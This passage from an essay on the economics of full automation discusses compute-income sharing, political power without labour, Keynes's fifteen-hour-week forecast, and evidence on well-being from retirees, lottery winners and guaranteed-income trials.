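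The fund might still buy the wrong shares. Patel asked what would happen if Anthropic became worthless and an unknown robotics company took over its business. A fund that owned a little of everything would reduce this risk. In Growiec and colleagues' model, the safest long-run investment is in chips and robots. AI software can run on any number of machines, so the machines become the scarce part and eventually earn nearly all the income. A tax on the use of AI software might raise a lot of money at first, but very little in the long run.

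Restrepo suggests treating compute like land or other natural resources and sharing the income from it. Altman has proposed "universal basic compute", after deciding that fixed cash payments wouldn't be enough on their own. Today this would bring people very little. If the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalent chips were rented around the clock at $2.35 an hour, they would earn about $410 billion a year, or $50 per person, before the cost of electricity and buildings. People would receive much more only if compute earned a large part of the world's income, as it eventually does in Restrepo's model.

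### Political power without labour

Under any of these arrangements, people would depend on a government that no longer needed their work. Barnett and colleagues don't think the rich could stop democracies from sharing the wealth. They cite research finding that campaign spending has only small effects on how people vote. They also argue that if the rich controlled politics, they would have abolished progressive income tax long ago. Instead, social spending in developed countries has risen over the past century from under 10% of GDP to between 15% and 35%.

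*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* argues that cheap AI labour would remove a major reason for states to serve their citizens, so there might be less redistribution in the future than now. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* also warns that powerful people would have less incentive to care about everyone else. The growth of social spending is weak evidence against these arguments, because it happened while states needed people to work, pay taxes and fight.

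Pensioners are better evidence for Barnett's side, since few of them work and rich democracies still spend heavily on them. After full automation, most voters would depend on public payments, and a party that promised to cut those payments would find it hard to win. The greater danger is that whoever controlled the AI could ignore the voters. Workers can bring down a government today with a general strike, but they would lose that power if machines did all the work.

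Imas worries about this kind of dependence and prefers shares to cheques because shareholders have property rights. A government could confiscate shares too, but the rich would have reason to resist because the same rights protect their fortunes. Shares that people can't sell might not give them much control, though. Ikeuchi expects those who control AI to remain more powerful than those who merely have access to it, even if everyone has an income.

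The outlook is worse for people in countries without an AI industry. If software owned in California replaces call-centre workers in Kenya, the Kenyan government may have no way to tax the owners. Trammell advises such countries to start buying shares now, through a national fund or by subsidising their citizens' purchases. Imas thinks a broad selection of shares would be enough if AI turns out like electricity, which mostly benefited the firms that used it. If a few AI companies keep most of the profits, poorer countries would need to own part of those companies, which would be harder to arrange.

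### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

Keynes expected rich countries to solve the problem of income and then struggle with free time. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that living standards would rise four- to eightfold within a century. People would still want some work to be content, and he thought three hours a day would be enough. He feared a general "nervous breakdown" among people who had learned to strive but not to enjoy themselves. He thought most of the idle rich of his own time had used their freedom badly.

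Keynes was right about living standards. *The 15-Hour Week* (Crafts, 2021) reports that British output per person was about five times as high in 2011 as in 1931. But men's working time fell only from 2,500 hours a year to 1,840, still well above the 780 hours a year of the fifteen-hour week he predicted.

People took much of their extra free time in retirement. In 1931 a British man of 20 could expect less than five years of retirement, and by 2011 he could expect more than sixteen. Over the same period, a man's lifetime hours outside paid work and sleep grew by 58%. Crafts estimates that Keynes, who didn't foresee how long people would live, would have predicted 53%. Some of this time went on housework, which men did more of as married women took paid jobs, so leisure grew by about 42%. Long retirements also help to explain the long working weeks, because people have to save for them.

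In the United States, the average working week stopped shrinking around 1970, at just under 39 hours. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, mainly blames inequality. Median family income grew 2.8% a year between 1947 and 1973 but only 0.3% a year over the next four decades, so most families never became as rich as Keynes had expected. Friedman also considers whether work became more pleasant as people left farms and factories, an explanation that fits the timing less well because that change began long before the 1970s.

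Inequality explains the timing well, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. If people kept working long hours only because their incomes had stalled, the people whose incomes grew most should have cut their hours most. In British time diaries, highly educated men did slightly more paid work in 2014 than in 1974, while less educated men did about 11% less.

One likely reason is that an hour off costs more when wages are high. A lawyer who earns $200 an hour gives up $200 to spend an hour in the garden. Another is the desire to feel superior to other people, which Keynes thought might never be satisfied. A lawyer who wants a better house than her colleagues have must work at least as many hours as they do.

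Full automation would change this calculation. If the lawyer received $100,000 a year in dividends and could earn $2 an hour, she would lose only a few dollars by taking an afternoon off, and a year of work would hardly help her outdo anyone. Keynes's forecast failed during a century in which work became much better paid, so its failure is a poor reason to expect people to keep working long hours after wages collapse.

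### Whether anyone would miss us

Restrepo thinks work has made people feel that others would miss them if they stopped working. If half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse. After AGI, he writes, "we would not be missed", because human skill would no longer noticeably affect living standards.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* argues that it is a mistake to measure human worth by the demand for labour. Care, friendship, parenting and art can be deeply valuable without a wage, even if machines can imitate some of what they produce. For example, a boy whose grandfather takes him fishing would miss his grandfather if a robot took his place, even if the robot caught more fish.

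Restrepo's claim is about workers as a whole. Losing any single nurse today would barely affect the economy, but it would matter to her patients and colleagues. Much of the feeling of being needed comes from people like these, and families, clubs and neighbourhoods could continue to provide it. They would be less help to an engineer who is proud of keeping a city's lights on, because the city would no longer need him.

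### People who already live without needing to work

Retirees seem to manage well. In British surveys from 2011 to 2015 that Crafts cites, people rated their life satisfaction at about 7.8 out of 10 at age 65 and 7.7 at 85, higher than at any age between 20 and 65. These figures compare people of different ages, so they don't show that retirement made anyone happier. Most retirees had also worked for decades and could feel they had earned their rest.

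Lotteries give a cleaner test of money's effects, because chance decides who wins. The economists Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw and found that winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, though the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. But Swedish winners cut their earnings only modestly on average, so the results are better evidence about having money than about not working.

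Trials of guaranteed income have the same limitation. Growiec and colleagues find that these trials have generally improved people's well-being and had little effect on how much they work. In one of the largest American trials, OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and they worked only one or two hours a week less than a comparison group. Few people could live on that amount, and everyone knew it would end, so quitting a job would have been risky. A permanent income of $150,000 might have a very different effect.

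All of these people also lived among others who worked. This could make life without a job look worse than it would be after full automation, since someone without a job today may feel ashamed or have nobody to spend weekdays with. It could also make such a life look better, since many retirees enjoy friendships and skills they gained at work, which a 20-year-old who never had a job would have to gain elsewhere.
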